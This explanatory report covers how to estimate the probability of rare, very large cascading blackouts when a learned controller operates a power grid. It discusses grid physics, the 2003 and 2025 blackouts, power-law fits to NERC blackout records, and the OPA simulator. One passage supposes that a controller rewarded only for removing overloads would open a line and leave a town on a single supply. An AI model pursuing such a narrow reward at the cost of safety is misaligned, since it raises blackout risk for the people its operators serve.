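# Estimating the probability of rare cascading blackouts when a learned controller operates the grid

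## How cascades happen, what a learned controller does, and which probability is wanted

A cascading blackout is a power failure that spreads through an electricity grid. When one component fails, the power it carried shifts onto others, some of which may overload and disconnect in turn. This chain of outages, called a cascade, continues until the grid reaches a new balance or goes dark, and each outage makes further outages more likely. Most faults never start a cascade, but the few that do can cause very large blackouts. The blackout of 14 August 2003 in the north-eastern United States and Ontario cut off 61,800 megawatts (MW) of demand and about 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

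Human dispatchers, helped by optimisation software, watch today's grids from control centres around the clock (*Power Grid Control with Graph-Based Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Researchers are now training software to make some of the dispatchers' decisions. A learned controller is a policy, fitted by machine learning, that maps grid measurements to control actions. Before handing decisions to one, a utility would want to know how likely a very large blackout would be. Large blackouts are too rare to estimate this from past events with much confidence, and learned controllers are too new to have an operating record. The question is also ambiguous, because people use "the probability of a blackout" for at least three different numbers.

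### How a grid stays in balance

Grids store little of the electricity they carry, so generators have to produce power at the moment customers use it. The grid's frequency, normally 60 cycles per second in North America and 50 in Europe, rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when demand exceeds generation. If it falls far enough, automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers to save the rest of the system, which is called load shedding. Engineers also usually measure a blackout's size by the load shed, which is the customer demand, in megawatts, that loses its supply.

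In an alternating-current grid, voltage depends on a separate balance of reactive power, which builds up and releases the electric and magnetic fields in equipment but does no useful work itself. Voltage falls when there is too little reactive power and rises when there is too much. The inquiry's final report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, explains that reactive power travels only short distances on heavily loaded lines, so operators need sources of it nearby.

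Power divides among all available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, roughly their resistance to alternating current. Operators cannot send it down a chosen line without control devices that are too expensive for general use. When a line trips (disconnects), its flow therefore shifts immediately to the remaining lines, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. An overloaded line heats up, stretches and sags, and if it touches a tree, it short-circuits.

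Relays protect equipment by measuring current and voltage and opening a circuit breaker when the readings look like a fault. The most common type on transmission lines divides voltage by current, because a short circuit produces a low ratio. Each of these relays has three zones. Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips it with no delay. Zone 2 reaches slightly past the far end and trips after a short delay. Zone 3 reaches well beyond the line, as a backup, and trips after a second or two. But a very heavy load combined with reduced voltage also produces a low ratio, so a zone 3 relay can disconnect a healthy line when the grid most needs it.

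The main defence against cascades is the N-1 rule, under which operators must run the grid so that it would survive the loss of any single component. Under the North American policy in force in 2003, operators had at most 30 minutes after a loss to return the grid to a state that could survive the next one. Operators in a few areas, such as dense cities, guard against two simultaneous losses.

### A toy cascade

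For example, a city might draw 270 MW through three parallel lines and have no generators of its own. The lines have equal impedance, so each carries 90 MW. Lines A and B can carry 130 MW each and line C can carry 150 MW, for a total of 410 MW, which is 140 MW more than the city draws.

| Stage | Line A | Line B | Line C | Load shed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 90 MW | 90 MW | 90 MW | 0 |
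| Lightning trips A | out | 135 MW (limit 130) | 135 MW (limit 150) | 0 |
| B trips on overload | out | out | 270 MW (limit 150) | 0 |
| C trips on overload | out | out | out | 270 MW |

A 5 MW overload on line B has blacked out the whole city. Had a dispatcher shed 10 MW immediately after A tripped, B would have carried exactly 130 MW and the other 260 MW of demand would have stayed on. The N-1 limit on the city's demand is also 260 MW, because with one line out the flow splits evenly between the other two, and the weaker of them can carry only 130 MW. At 270 MW, the operators were already violating the N-1 rule before A tripped.

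Now suppose the operators obey it, with demand at 250 MW. A trips, B and C settle at 125 MW each, and every line is within its limit. Twenty minutes later C touches a tree, B has to carry all 250 MW, and the city loses power. To guard against that, the operators would have had to cut the flow to 130 MW, which in a city with no generators means disconnecting 120 MW of customers as a precaution. Few dispatchers would want to justify that afterwards, and the Task Force recommended legal protection for operators who shed load under approved guidelines.

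The flow calculation in this example is a small case of DC power flow, a linear approximation that most of the cascade simulators discussed later rely on. *Line Failure Localization of Power Networks Part I* (2020) states it as two laws. Power is conserved at every node, so whatever a node injects must leave along its lines. And the flow on a line from node i to node j follows a version of Ohm's law:

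flow = (θᵢ − θⱼ) / x

Here θ is the voltage phase angle at a node (how far its alternating cycle runs ahead of or behind those at other nodes) and x is the line's reactance, the main part of its impedance. Lines A, B and C join the same two nodes, so they share one angle difference and, with equal reactance, carry equal flows. A simulator solves these equations, removes every line above its limit, and repeats until no line exceeds its limit. If the grid breaks into islands, the simulator cuts generation or demand in each until the two match.

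*The Impact of the Topology on Cascading Failures in Electric Power Grids* (2014) reports that DC power flow is 7 to 10 times faster to compute than the full alternating-current version, with an average error in line flows of up to 5%. That paper and *A network approach for power grid robustness against cascading failures* (2015) both assume that a breaker opens the moment flow exceeds the limit, which is a cruder simplification than DC power flow. In Ohio in 2003, one line carried 160 to 180% of its normal rating for 20 minutes before it tripped. DC power flow also leaves out voltage and reactive power, and that omission matters more than the 5% error.

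### Two real cascades

The 2003 cascade had a slow part and a fast part. From 15:05, high-voltage lines around Cleveland and Akron began tripping because they touched untrimmed trees, at loads below their ratings. For an hour the grid readjusted after each loss. At 16:05:57 a zone 3 relay disconnected the Sammis-Star line, a main route into northern Ohio. The line had no fault, but its current was high and its voltage low, so the relay operated as designed. In the next five minutes, zone 3 relays tripped another thirteen important lines. Automatic load shedding around Cleveland cut about 1,750 MW, which was too little. By 16:13 the grid had lost more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants.

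The Task Force wrote that after the Sammis-Star line tripped, the relays acted too fast for operators or automatic equipment to intervene effectively. Yet modelling in the same report suggests that automatic load shedding triggered by low voltage, which north-east Ohio did not have, might have removed enough demand about three minutes later to reduce or prevent the overloads that followed. The two statements are compatible if the first concerns only the tools that existed that day. The actions available to a learned controller therefore matter as much as its skill in choosing them. A controller that can only reroute power on a scale of minutes could have helped during the slow hour before the line tripped, but in the fast minutes afterwards, only something able to shed load within seconds stood much chance.

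The blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal worked differently. Voltage rose, generators disconnected, and voltage rose further. According to the trade publication Digital Substation, Spain lost 25,638 MW and Portugal 5,900 MW, the whole national load in both cases, in a cascade of roughly 90 seconds. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission operators, summarises the official expert panel's final report, which attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage and reactive power control, and rapid disconnections of generators. According to ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, it was the first blackout in continental Europe in which generators disconnected in a cascade while voltage climbed.

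Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout* reports that load shedding activated in both countries but could not stop a blackout caused by overvoltage. A likely reason is that disconnecting customers tends to raise voltage further, because lightly loaded lines produce reactive power, which pushes voltage up. A simulator built on DC power flow cannot represent this kind of cascade, so its estimates implicitly give such events a probability of zero.

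### What a learned controller does

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and in a learned controller it is usually a neural network. Malik (2026) writes the policy as π(a | s) in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*. This is the probability of choosing action a when the grid is in state s (line loadings, generator outputs, demand, and which lines are in service). The next state depends on the current state, the action, and disturbances nobody controls, such as a storm or a swing in demand.

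Reinforcement learning fits that network by trial and error, normally in a simulator. After each step the simulator returns a reward, for instance a positive number for keeping the lights on and a penalty for overloads. Training adjusts the network to maximise the expected discounted sum of rewards,

J = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The E is worth noticing. Malik points out that maximising an expected reward gives no hard guarantee against catastrophic actions, and some invented numbers show how weak the training pressure can be. Say normal operation earns 1 point a step, a huge blackout costs 10,000 points, and the policy causes one every ten million steps. The blackouts lower its average reward by a thousandth of a point per step. At one decision every five minutes, they come about 95 years apart. A training run could easily contain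 none.

Han, Xu and Hill (2026), in *Power Grid Topology Control*, sort the available actions by what they adjust: generation, demand or the network itself. The main ones are these:

- Switching a line out of service or back in.
- Switching busbars. A busbar is the conductor inside a substation where lines meet, and splitting one in two changes which lines connect to which.
- Redispatch, which means raising the output of some generators and lowering that of others.
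- Shedding load, which operators normally keep for when everything else has failed.

Switching is attractive because it uses breakers that utilities already own, while redispatch and load reductions usually cost money. But it can remove an overload while making a blackout more likely. Suppose two lines feed a town that draws 120 MW. The first has half the reactance of the second, so it carries 80 MW against a limit of 60 MW, while the second carries 40 MW against a limit of 150 MW. Opening the first line removes the overload, because the second can carry all 120 MW. However, the town then depends on a single line, and a lightning strike on that line could black it out. A controller whose reward depends only on overloads would still be rewarded for opening the first line.

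Controllers also differ in which of these actions they may take. Malik's can switch lines, reconfigure the network and redispatch generators, but its listed actions do not include load shedding. A probability estimated for one set of permitted actions does not apply to another.

### Advice and control in today's control rooms

Grids have long used closed-loop control, in which equipment takes a measurement and acts on it with no person in between. Relays and automatic load shedding work this way, following fixed rules that engineers can read. Closed-loop control by a learned policy would be new on the transmission grid.

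Most current uses of AI in grid operation are advisory. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the tools as still at the pilot stage. It cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70% of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23% for daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators told the agency that they preferred software to have an advisory role in critical decisions. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), a white paper from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, also presents machine learning as a source of insights and recommendations for its staff.

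The projects announced in 2026 follow the same pattern. In May, Air Space Intelligence (2026), a software vendor, announced a collaboration with the utility National Grid to give planners and operators recommendations. In July, the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services said they would test AI tools in the laboratory's operations centre, and a researcher at the laboratory told AZoM, a science news site, that the human would make the decision. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the department's Genesis Mission is paying for tools to manage grid operations and support operators in real time. These are research programmes and plans, so they are weak evidence of what will eventually run in a control room.

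Some software comes closer to acting on its own in local distribution networks and in buildings. NS Energy's *DSOs Turn to AI for Grid Stability* describes a German project that built prototype AI controllers for low-voltage local networks and tested grid control in simulation. AI also automatically adjusts heating and cooling in commercial buildings, which changes demand but doesn't give the software control over transmission lines.

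None of these sources describes a transmission grid where a learned controller chooses and carries out actions without a person's approval, and Malik, writing in April 2026, calls real-world deployment "limited". Such a deployment may still exist, since nearly all of the named projects are American or German and these sources may not cover what control centres do elsewhere, for instance in China.

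### Which probability is wanted

The quantity that comes up most naturally in conversation is the probability that a cascade starts: given some initial fault, how likely is it that further outages follow? The second is the yearly rate of blackouts above a given size. Write λ(x) for the expected number of blackouts per year with load shed greater than x megawatts. If N faults occur each year, p is the probability that a fault starts a cascade, and q(x) is the probability that a cascade, once started, sheds more than x, then

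λ(x) = N × p × q(x)

for blackouts that begin this way. The third quantity is the change in that rate when a learned controller replaces the present operators and software:

Δλ(x) = λ(x) with the learned controller − λ(x) with present operation

Confusing these quantities can reverse a conclusion. Suppose a grid has 1,000 faults a year, 1 in 500 faults starts a cascade, and 1 in 40 cascades sheds more than 10,000 MW. That makes two cascades and 0.05 very large blackouts a year. A learned controller then halves the chance that a fault starts a cascade by rerouting power and running lines closer to their limits. As a result, the cascades that do start spread further, and 1 in 10 now sheds more than 10,000 MW. The grid now has one cascade and 0.1 very large blackouts a year. Someone who measured only the chance that a fault starts a cascade would conclude that the grid was twice as safe, even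 though very large blackouts had become twice as frequent. The numbers are hypothetical, but the pattern is physically possible.

Plotting λ(x) against x gives the exceedance curve, which slopes downwards because larger blackouts are rarer. The reciprocal, 1/λ(x), is the return period, the average time between blackouts larger than x. Dagle's *What every power system engineer needs to know about August 10, 1996* lists nine major North American blackouts from November 1965 to August 2003, a span of about 38 years. Counting them gives a rough curve.

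| Load shed above | Blackouts in the list | Rate per year | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 MW | 8 | 0.21 | about 5 years |
| 10,000 MW | 5 | 0.13 | about 8 years |
| 30,000 MW | 2 | 0.05 | 19 years |
| 60,000 MW | 1 | 0.03 | 38 years |

These rates are only good enough to illustrate the method. Dagle's list is a selection of famous events, with only one below 6,000 MW, so it cannot show how common smaller blackouts are. It also begins and ends with a blackout, which pushes the rates up. The bottom row rests on one event, which happened in 2003, so a count made at the end of 2002 would have put the rate of blackouts above 60,000 MW at zero. Blackout sizes are heavy-tailed (very large ones are much more common than a bell curve would suggest), so the largest blackouts matter most, but their rates are the least well measured.

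A return period is an average, so large blackouts need not be evenly spaced. If they occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − exp(−λT). For a 38-year return period (λ = 1/38 per year), that is about 23% over any ten years, including the ten years right after a large blackout.

A decision about using a learned controller should depend on how much it would change the blackout rate. The rate under present operation is already well above zero, so an imperfect controller could still be an improvement, but even a controller with a low rate would be worse if the dispatchers' rate was lower. The change also depends on who else is using such tools. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, ran thousands of simulations of a power grid while increasing the number of operators with AI. Past a certain number, the performance of the whole grid began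 to decline because operators without AI struggled to understand their neighbours' unexpected actions. RAND reported overall performance rather than a blackout rate, but the result suggests that a trial with one controller on one part of a grid could miss an effect that appears only when many are running.

The two terms in the subtraction also rest on very different evidence. Present operation has decades of blackout records, though they include few very large blackouts. No public operating record exists for a transmission grid under a learned controller, so that term has to come from simulation.

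## What blackout records say about the largest events

Blackout records contain hundreds of events of a few hundred megawatts and only a handful above 10,000 MW. Extreme-value theory, a branch of statistics, uses the pattern among the more common sizes to estimate how often the rare ones occur. Engineers use the same approach to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of river levels. For blackouts, the method gives usable estimates up to about the size of the largest event on record, but estimates for larger events depend on assumptions that nobody can check against the record.

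### From a threshold to an extrapolation

The method has four steps:

1. Choose a threshold u, in megawatts.
2. Keep only the blackouts larger than u, called exceedances, and divide their number by the years of record. This gives λ(u), their yearly rate.
3. Fit a distribution to their sizes.
4. Multiply λ(u) by the fitted probability that an exceedance is larger than x. Here x can lie beyond anything in the record.

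The justification for step 3 is a result called the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem. Take almost any distribution in common use and look only at the amounts by which observations exceed a threshold. As the threshold rises, those amounts come closer and closer to one family of curves, the generalized Pareto distribution:

P(X − u > y, given X > u) ≈ (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ sets the scale and ξ sets the shape. If ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, and the exceedance curve approaches a straight line on log-log axes. The steepness of that line is the tail index, α = 1/ξ, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. If ξ is zero, the formula becomes an exponential, and very large events are extremely rare. If ξ is negative, sizes have an upper limit. Most of the practical difficulty comes from choosing the threshold, because the theorem doesn't specify how high it has to be.

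Blackout studies mostly use the plain Pareto distribution, the special case in which σ = ξu. The rate above any size x is then

λ(x) = λ(u) × (x/u)^(−α)

With α = 1, blackouts twice as large are half as frequent.

The usual way to find α is the Hill estimator. For n exceedances of sizes x₁ to xₙ,

α̂ = n / [ln(x₁/u) + ln(x₂/u) + … + ln(xₙ/u)]

with a standard error of about α̂/√n. Suppose a record has five blackouts above a 1,000 MW threshold, of 1,200, 1,500, 2,000, 4,000 and 12,000 MW. The logarithms add up to 5.15, so α̂ is 0.97, with a standard error of 0.43. If the largest blackout had been 24,000 MW instead, the estimate would fall only to 0.86, while the average size would jump from 4,140 to 6,540 MW. Taking logarithms keeps one huge event from dominating the result.

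The Hill estimator is a maximum-likelihood method, meaning that it picks the α under which the observed sizes are most probable. Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend it over the older habit of drawing a line through a histogram on log-log axes. They tested both on 10,000 artificial values with a true tail index of 1.5. The histogram line gave 0.39 and maximum likelihood gave 1.50. (Their own α describes the probability density and is one higher than the α used here, which is a common source of confusion when comparing papers.)

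A low threshold includes ordinary blackouts that don't lie on the straight line, which biases α, while a high one leaves few events and makes α very uncertain. Many blackout studies now choose the threshold with a procedure proposed by Clauset and his co-authors. For each candidate threshold, they fit α and measure the largest gap between the fitted and observed cumulative curves (the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance), and they keep the threshold with the smallest gap. A further test gives a p-value, which is roughly the share of artificial datasets, drawn from the fitted power law, that match it worse than the real data do. They reject the power law if p is 0.1 or less.

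Nesti, Sloothaak and Zwart (2020) warn in *Emergence of scale-free blackout sizes in power grids* that any automatic choice of threshold is imperfect. They also plot α against the threshold and check that the chosen value lies on a flat stretch of the curve.

### The North American record

The most heavily studied data come from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees the reliability of the continent's grids. Carreras, Newman and Dobson (2016), in *North American blackout time series statistics and implications for blackout risk*, analysed 22 years of its records, from 1984 to 2006. The reporting criteria included:

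- an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW for more than 15 minutes;
- emergency load shedding of at least 100 MW;
- loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or longer.

The eastern and western grids run separately, so a cascade in one doesn't normally spread to the other, and the paper fits each on its own as well as all of North America together. These are its results for load shed, using Clauset's method:

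| Grid | Threshold | Blackouts above it | α | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western | 260 MW | 102 | 0.98 ± 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Eastern | 245 MW | 204 | 0.82 ± 0.06 | 0.04 |
| All North America | 850 MW | 123 | 1.16 ± 0.10 | 0.45 |

A power law fits the western data well but not the eastern data. Carreras and colleagues attribute the poor eastern fit to too few large blackouts. That explanation is not very convincing, since the eastern fit uses twice as many events as the western one, and a shortage of data usually makes a bad fit harder to detect. It seems at least as likely that the eastern distribution isn't a power law. If the eastern α is correct, a blackout above 60,000 MW should occur about every ten years, but Dagle's list of major blackouts has one in 38 years.

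In *Large Blackouts in North America*, Hines, Apt and Talukdar scale every blackout in the same NERC record to electricity demand in 2000 and report α at three thresholds. The standard errors and return periods below follow from their figures and the formulas above.

| Threshold | Blackouts above it | α | Standard error | Return period of 100,000 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 MW | 317 | 0.90 | 0.05 | about 14 years |
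| 500 MW | 214 | 0.97 | 0.07 | about 18 years |
| 1,016 MW | about 120 | 1.19 | 0.11 | about 45 years |

The standard error doubles from the top row to the bottom because a higher threshold leaves fewer events. But α also rises by much more than the standard errors would explain, probably because medium-sized blackouts flatten the line at low thresholds and bias the estimate. An analyst who trusted the first row would expect a 100,000 MW blackout three times as often as one who trusted the last. Neither row's standard error reflects this difference, because it is calculated on the assumption that the threshold is right.

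Weather also caused most of the largest recorded blackouts, which makes the record harder to use for studying cascades. Ten of the 15 largest blackouts listed by Hines and colleagues came from hurricanes, ice storms and other storms that damaged equipment over a wide area. Many reports are too brief to show whether a cascade made the damage worse. A learned controller might stop a cascade but could do little about widespread equipment damage, and a tail index fitted to all these events describes both together.

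### Extrapolating the western record

The western figures are the best available basis for an extrapolation. There were 102 blackouts above 260 MW in 22 years, or 4.6 a year. With α = 0.98, the rate above 10,000 MW is

λ(10,000) = 4.6 × (10,000/260)^(−0.98) ≈ 0.13 per year

and the rate above 30,000 MW is about 0.044 per year. The table gives the corresponding return periods, along with those for α two standard errors lower and higher. Its last row is the whole western grid, which Carreras and colleagues put at roughly 150,000 MW.

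| Load shed above | α = 0.78 | α = 0.98 | α = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 MW | 4 years | 8 years | 16 years |
| 30,000 MW | 9 years | 23 years | 59 years |
| 150,000 MW | 31 years | 110 years | 390 years |

The highest and lowest estimates of the return period differ by a factor of about 4 at 10,000 MW, nearly 7 at 30,000 MW and almost 13 at 150,000 MW. The gap widens because an error in the slope of the line has more effect the further the line is extended. The count of 102 events adds an uncertainty of roughly 10%, which is small by comparison.

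The record allows one check of the fitted line. The line implies 0.97 western blackouts above 30,000 MW in the 22 years, and there was one, a cascade on 10 August 1996 that shed 30,390 MW. It also implies 2.9 blackouts above 10,000 MW, and there were two, the August cascade and one on 2 July 1996 that shed 11,850 MW.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The August 1996 blackout is one of the 102 events used to estimate α, so the test is not independent. Also, a single event in 22 years is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a return period from about 4 to nearly 900 years. Extrapolation narrows that range to between 9 and 59 years because it also uses the smaller blackouts, but this holds only if the line stays straight.

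The size of the August blackout is also in some doubt. The NERC database listed its load shed as zero. Carreras and colleagues replaced the zero with 30,390 MW from an expert account, and raised the figure for the July blackout from 2,500 MW, explaining that several parties have to file these reports soon after the event. Hines and colleagues list the August blackout at 12,500 MW, which would leave no western blackout above 30,000 MW.

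The Hill estimator is fairly robust to errors this large. Undoing all four of the corrections that Carreras and his co-authors made to large western blackouts, while keeping the threshold at 260 MW, raises α only from 0.98 to about 1.05 and lengthens the return period for 30,000 MW from 23 years to about 31. Simply counting events in the uncorrected database would have found none above even 10,000 MW.

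### Why averages fail

It would be convenient to describe blackout risk with one number, such as the average size. For a Pareto distribution cut off at some largest size M, the average is approximately

α u^α × ∫ x^(−α) dx, taken from u to M

If α is above 1, the mean approaches αu/(α − 1) as M grows. If α is 1 or less, it grows without limit, so the mean is infinite when blackout size has no maximum. At α = 1, blackouts between 1,000 and 10,000 MW are a tenth as common as those between 100 and 1,000 MW but ten times larger on average, so both ranges add the same amount to the mean. Each further tenfold range adds that amount again, so the mean keeps growing as M increases.

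The true average blackout size is finite, because no grid can shed infinite load, but it takes a very long time to measure. Carreras and colleagues drew 200,000 artificial blackouts from the size distribution of western blackouts above 100 MW, which occur about five times a year. The average was about 1,500 MW and the standard deviation about 4,500 MW. A one-year average came within 500 MW of the true average only 15% of the time, and a ten-year average did so slightly more than half the time. If a utility installed a learned controller that cut the average blackout by a third, comparing the ten years before with the ten years after would probably not reveal the improvement.

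The same objection applies to conditional value at risk, a measure popular in finance and engineering. It is the average of the worst few per cent of outcomes, so it excludes the small events, leaving only the ones that make averages unstable.

Local networks have the same problem. Ahmad and Dobson (2025), in *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost*, examined 6 to 17 years of outages at each of five American distribution utilities, which deliver power from the transmission grid to homes and businesses. The tail index of customer cost ranged from 0.73 to 1.47, and the whole 95% confidence interval was below 1 for three of the five utilities. The highest value came from a mainly urban utility.

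They recommend averaging the logarithms of the costs instead, which is closely related to the Hill estimator and converges quickly. *Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (Ahmad and Dobson, 2026) applies the idea to customer minutes without power. SALEDI is a yearly index that adds up the logarithms of the sizes of large events, and it needs about 200 of these events to reach a relative error of 10%. If event sizes follow a Pareto distribution capped at a month-long blackout of every customer, an index without the logarithm needs between 18,000 and 370,000 events for the same accuracy.

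Large events at these utilities come mostly from extreme weather damaging many pieces of equipment, so their tail indices shouldn't be used for transmission cascades. The statistical lesson still applies to cascades because it depends only on α.

The heavy tail also affects which blackouts deserve the most attention. Carreras and colleagues defined risk as probability times cost and compared medium blackouts (100 to 1,000 MW) with large ones (above 1,000 MW) on the western grid. They assumed that larger blackouts last longer, so that cost grows as load shed to the power 1.5. Under that assumption, large blackouts carried about 12 times the risk of medium ones. If cost is proportional to load shed, the ratio falls below 3. Adding one hypothetical blackout of the whole grid to the record raises the first ratio to 55 and the second to about 5.

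The lower ratios may be more accurate, because Hines and colleagues found no significant correlation between a blackout's size and its duration, though both groups report problems with the quality of the duration data. Large blackouts carry more risk than medium ones under either assumption, but how much more is very uncertain.

### Where the heavy tail might come from

If researchers knew what produces the power law, they would have better grounds for extending it to larger blackouts. Two explanations have received most of the attention, and they have different implications for a new controller.

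One explanation is self-organized criticality. As grains of sand fall onto a pile, its sides steepen until avalanches of every size occur, without anyone tuning the pile. On this account, growing demand pushes a grid towards its limits and upgrades after each blackout pull it back, which keeps the grid near a critical point where a small fault can start a cascade of any size. Carreras, Newman and Dobson have developed this view, partly with the OPA model, which simulates long series of blackouts on a growing grid.

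If it is right, past blackouts should affect later ones. The Hurst exponent measures this dependence, with 0.5 meaning none. The support is modest at best. For load shed, Carreras and colleagues found exponents of 0.60 in the East and 0.46 in the West, and they call the western result less conclusive.

Weron and Simonsen raised a separate objection in *Blackouts, risk, and fat-tailed distributions*. They expected a self-organized critical system to produce exponentially distributed gaps between blackouts, but found more long gaps in the NERC record up to 2002 than an exponential distribution allows. Carreras and colleagues reply that the gaps reflect the triggers, such as storms, and not how the grid responds to them. They also show that random triggers whose rate drifts slowly over time fit the data. The reply seems sound, but it only answers the objection and adds no evidence for the theory.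 European data also give the theory little support. *Analysis of major failures in Europe's power grid* (2009) reports moderate support for a power law in two of three measures of size, with very few events in the power-law range.

Nesti and colleagues offer a much simpler explanation, that blackout sizes have a heavy tail because city populations do. When a cascade splits a grid into islands, an island with too little generation has to shed load roughly in proportion to its population. City populations follow a power law, and the largest of several such numbers usually makes up most of their sum. So a very large blackout typically happens when a very large city ends up in an island with too little generation. In American data, the tail index was 1.37 for city populations and 1.31 ± 0.08 for blackouts between 2002 and 2018, measured by customers affected.

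The match is striking but depends on the dataset. Using the older NERC record, Carreras and colleagues found an exponent of 0.82 ± 0.05 for customers affected across North America, well below 1.37. Nesti and colleagues write that modern methods clearly indicate a finite mean, citing the 2016 Carreras paper. But a finite mean requires an exponent above 1, and that paper's western estimate for load shed, 0.98 ± 0.10, could lie on either side of 1.

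In their simulations of the German grid at moderate loading, nearly 98% of blackouts involved only one split, as the theory predicts. But blackout sizes in those simulations did not follow a power law. They attribute this to the simulated network, which had fewer than 600 nodes and fixed city populations.

If the grid is self-organizing, a controller that prevents many small blackouts might make large ones more frequent some years later, because fewer blackouts could mean fewer upgrades and heavier loading. Carreras and colleagues warn of this delayed effect for blackout prevention in general. If the tail instead comes from city sizes, the controller could lower the whole exceedance curve but could not change its slope, so a measured reduction in medium-sized blackouts would give a fair estimate of the reduction in huge ones.

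Both mechanisms could be at work. Hartmann, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting and modeling power-law distributions in empirical outage data of power systems*, reviewed these theories and others and concluded that nobody has yet given a full explanation. The blackout studies they list from New Zealand, China, Norway and Sweden give tail indices of about 0.6 to 0.8 when converted to the α used here, so heavy tails also occur outside North America.

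### Where the straight line might end

Any grid has a largest possible blackout, which is the loss of everything. Strictly speaking, a quantity with an upper limit cannot have a positive ξ in the limit that the theorem describes, so a Pareto line can only be an approximation over a middle range of sizes. Ahmad and Dobson deal with this by using a bounded Pareto distribution. With largest size M, it is

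P(X > x, given X > u) = (x^(−α) − M^(−α)) / (u^(−α) − M^(−α))

Setting M to 150,000 MW for the western grid and keeping α at 0.98 lengthens the return period for a 30,000 MW blackout from 23 years to about 28. The return period for a 100,000 MW blackout triples, from 74 years to about 220.

The formula assumes that the exceedance curve bends down smoothly near the limit, but it may not. Once a cascade has taken out most of a grid, the rest may be too weak to survive, which would make total blackouts more common than nearly total ones. Spain and Portugal both lost their whole national load in April 2025. Carreras and colleagues note that theoretical models can produce either pattern, depending on how strongly outages propagate, and that the North American record can't be used to tell which is right because no total blackout has happened there. So it isn't clear whether the plain Pareto line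 overestimates or underestimates the rate of total blackouts.

Even well below the limit, the line may not be straight. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of size follows a bell curve, bends gently downwards on log-log axes, and the bend is easy to miss over the range of a typical blackout record. When Ahmad and Dobson compared Pareto and lognormal distributions on data from five distribution utilities, they could not tell with a standard test which fit better. The choice still greatly affects how much data is needed. For their urban utility, it takes about 18,000 events to estimate the average size of a large event accurately under the bounded Pareto, and about 700 under a bounded lognormal.

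In the NERC record, α rises with the threshold, as it would if the curve bent downward. Hines and colleagues tested one such curve, the Weibull distribution, and rejected it as a far worse fit than the power law. Its p-value of 0.04 at the 300 MW threshold supports them, but the p-value of 0.19 at 1,016 MW is not a rejection by Clauset's standard. Their estimate of North America's once-in-a-century blackout, 186,000 MW, is larger than the entire western grid and assumes that the line stays straight well past the largest event in the data. A small change in slope, from an α of 1.2 to 1.15, raises the estimate to 233,000 MW.

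Extrapolation also assumes that the grid and the way people report its failures stay the same. Hines and colleagues found no sign that large blackouts became rarer between 1984 and 2006. But reports of smaller ones roughly doubled after 1998, possibly because utilities became more diligent about reporting, and most of 1998 is missing from the record. The data end in 2006 and include no blackout driven by rising voltage, as the Iberian one was.

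A learned controller would be another change to the grid, and perhaps a large one. If it lowered the western α from 0.98 to 0.88 without changing the number of blackouts above 260 MW, blackouts above 30,000 MW would become about 60% more frequent, occurring every 14 years on average instead of every 23. That shift in α equals one standard error of the western estimate, which is based on 22 years of records.

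## Simulating decades of blackouts on a synthetic grid

The western record covers 22 years and contains at most one blackout above 30,000 MW. A simulator can generate centuries of blackouts in days or weeks. It also lets researchers change how the grid operates and see how the exceedance curve moves, which no utility could try on real customers.

OPA is a long-established simulator of this kind. It is named after the institutions that developed it: Oak Ridge National Laboratory, the Power Systems Engineering Research Center and the University of Alaska. OPA can reproduce the western record closely, but only after some tuning. It simulates only one mechanism, line overloading.

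### One simulated day

OPA has a fast loop, which simulates one possible cascade per day, and a slow loop, which changes the grid between days. Dobson, Carreras and colleagues (2007), in *Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts*, describe both. The fast loop has five steps:

1. Vary customer demand at random around the average daily peak.
2. Let each line fail with a small probability p₀, to represent lightning, bad weather and operating errors.
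3. Work out the new flows with DC power flow, and use linear programming (a standard optimisation method) to choose generator outputs that respect every limit. The program sheds load only when nothing else works.
4. Trip each line that reached its limit in step 3 with probability p₁.
5. If any line tripped, go back to step 3. If none did, record the total load shed and end the day.

The three-line city from the toy cascade shows what this does. The city draws 270 MW, lightning trips line A, and lines B and C can carry 130 and 150 MW. OPA immediately sheds 10 MW, which leaves B exactly at its limit, so B trips with probability p₁. If it does, C can carry only 150 MW, and OPA sheds another 110 MW. C is now at its limit and may trip as well. With p₁ at 0.03, the possible outcomes are:

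| Lines that trip after A | Probability | Load shed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | 10 MW |
| B | 2.9% | 120 MW |
| B and C | 0.09% | 270 MW |

In the original example, where nobody shed load, the same fault always blacked out the whole city. OPA in effect assumes a perfect dispatcher who sees every line and sheds exactly the right amount of load before anything else trips. p₁ therefore has to account for everything that goes wrong in practice, including slow reactions and faulty relays.

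### From days to centuries

After each simulated day, the slow loop raises all demand very slightly. If there was a blackout, the slow loop also raises the limits of the lines involved, because engineers usually reinforce equipment that has failed. When spare generating capacity gets too low, it adds generation, but it never adds new lines.

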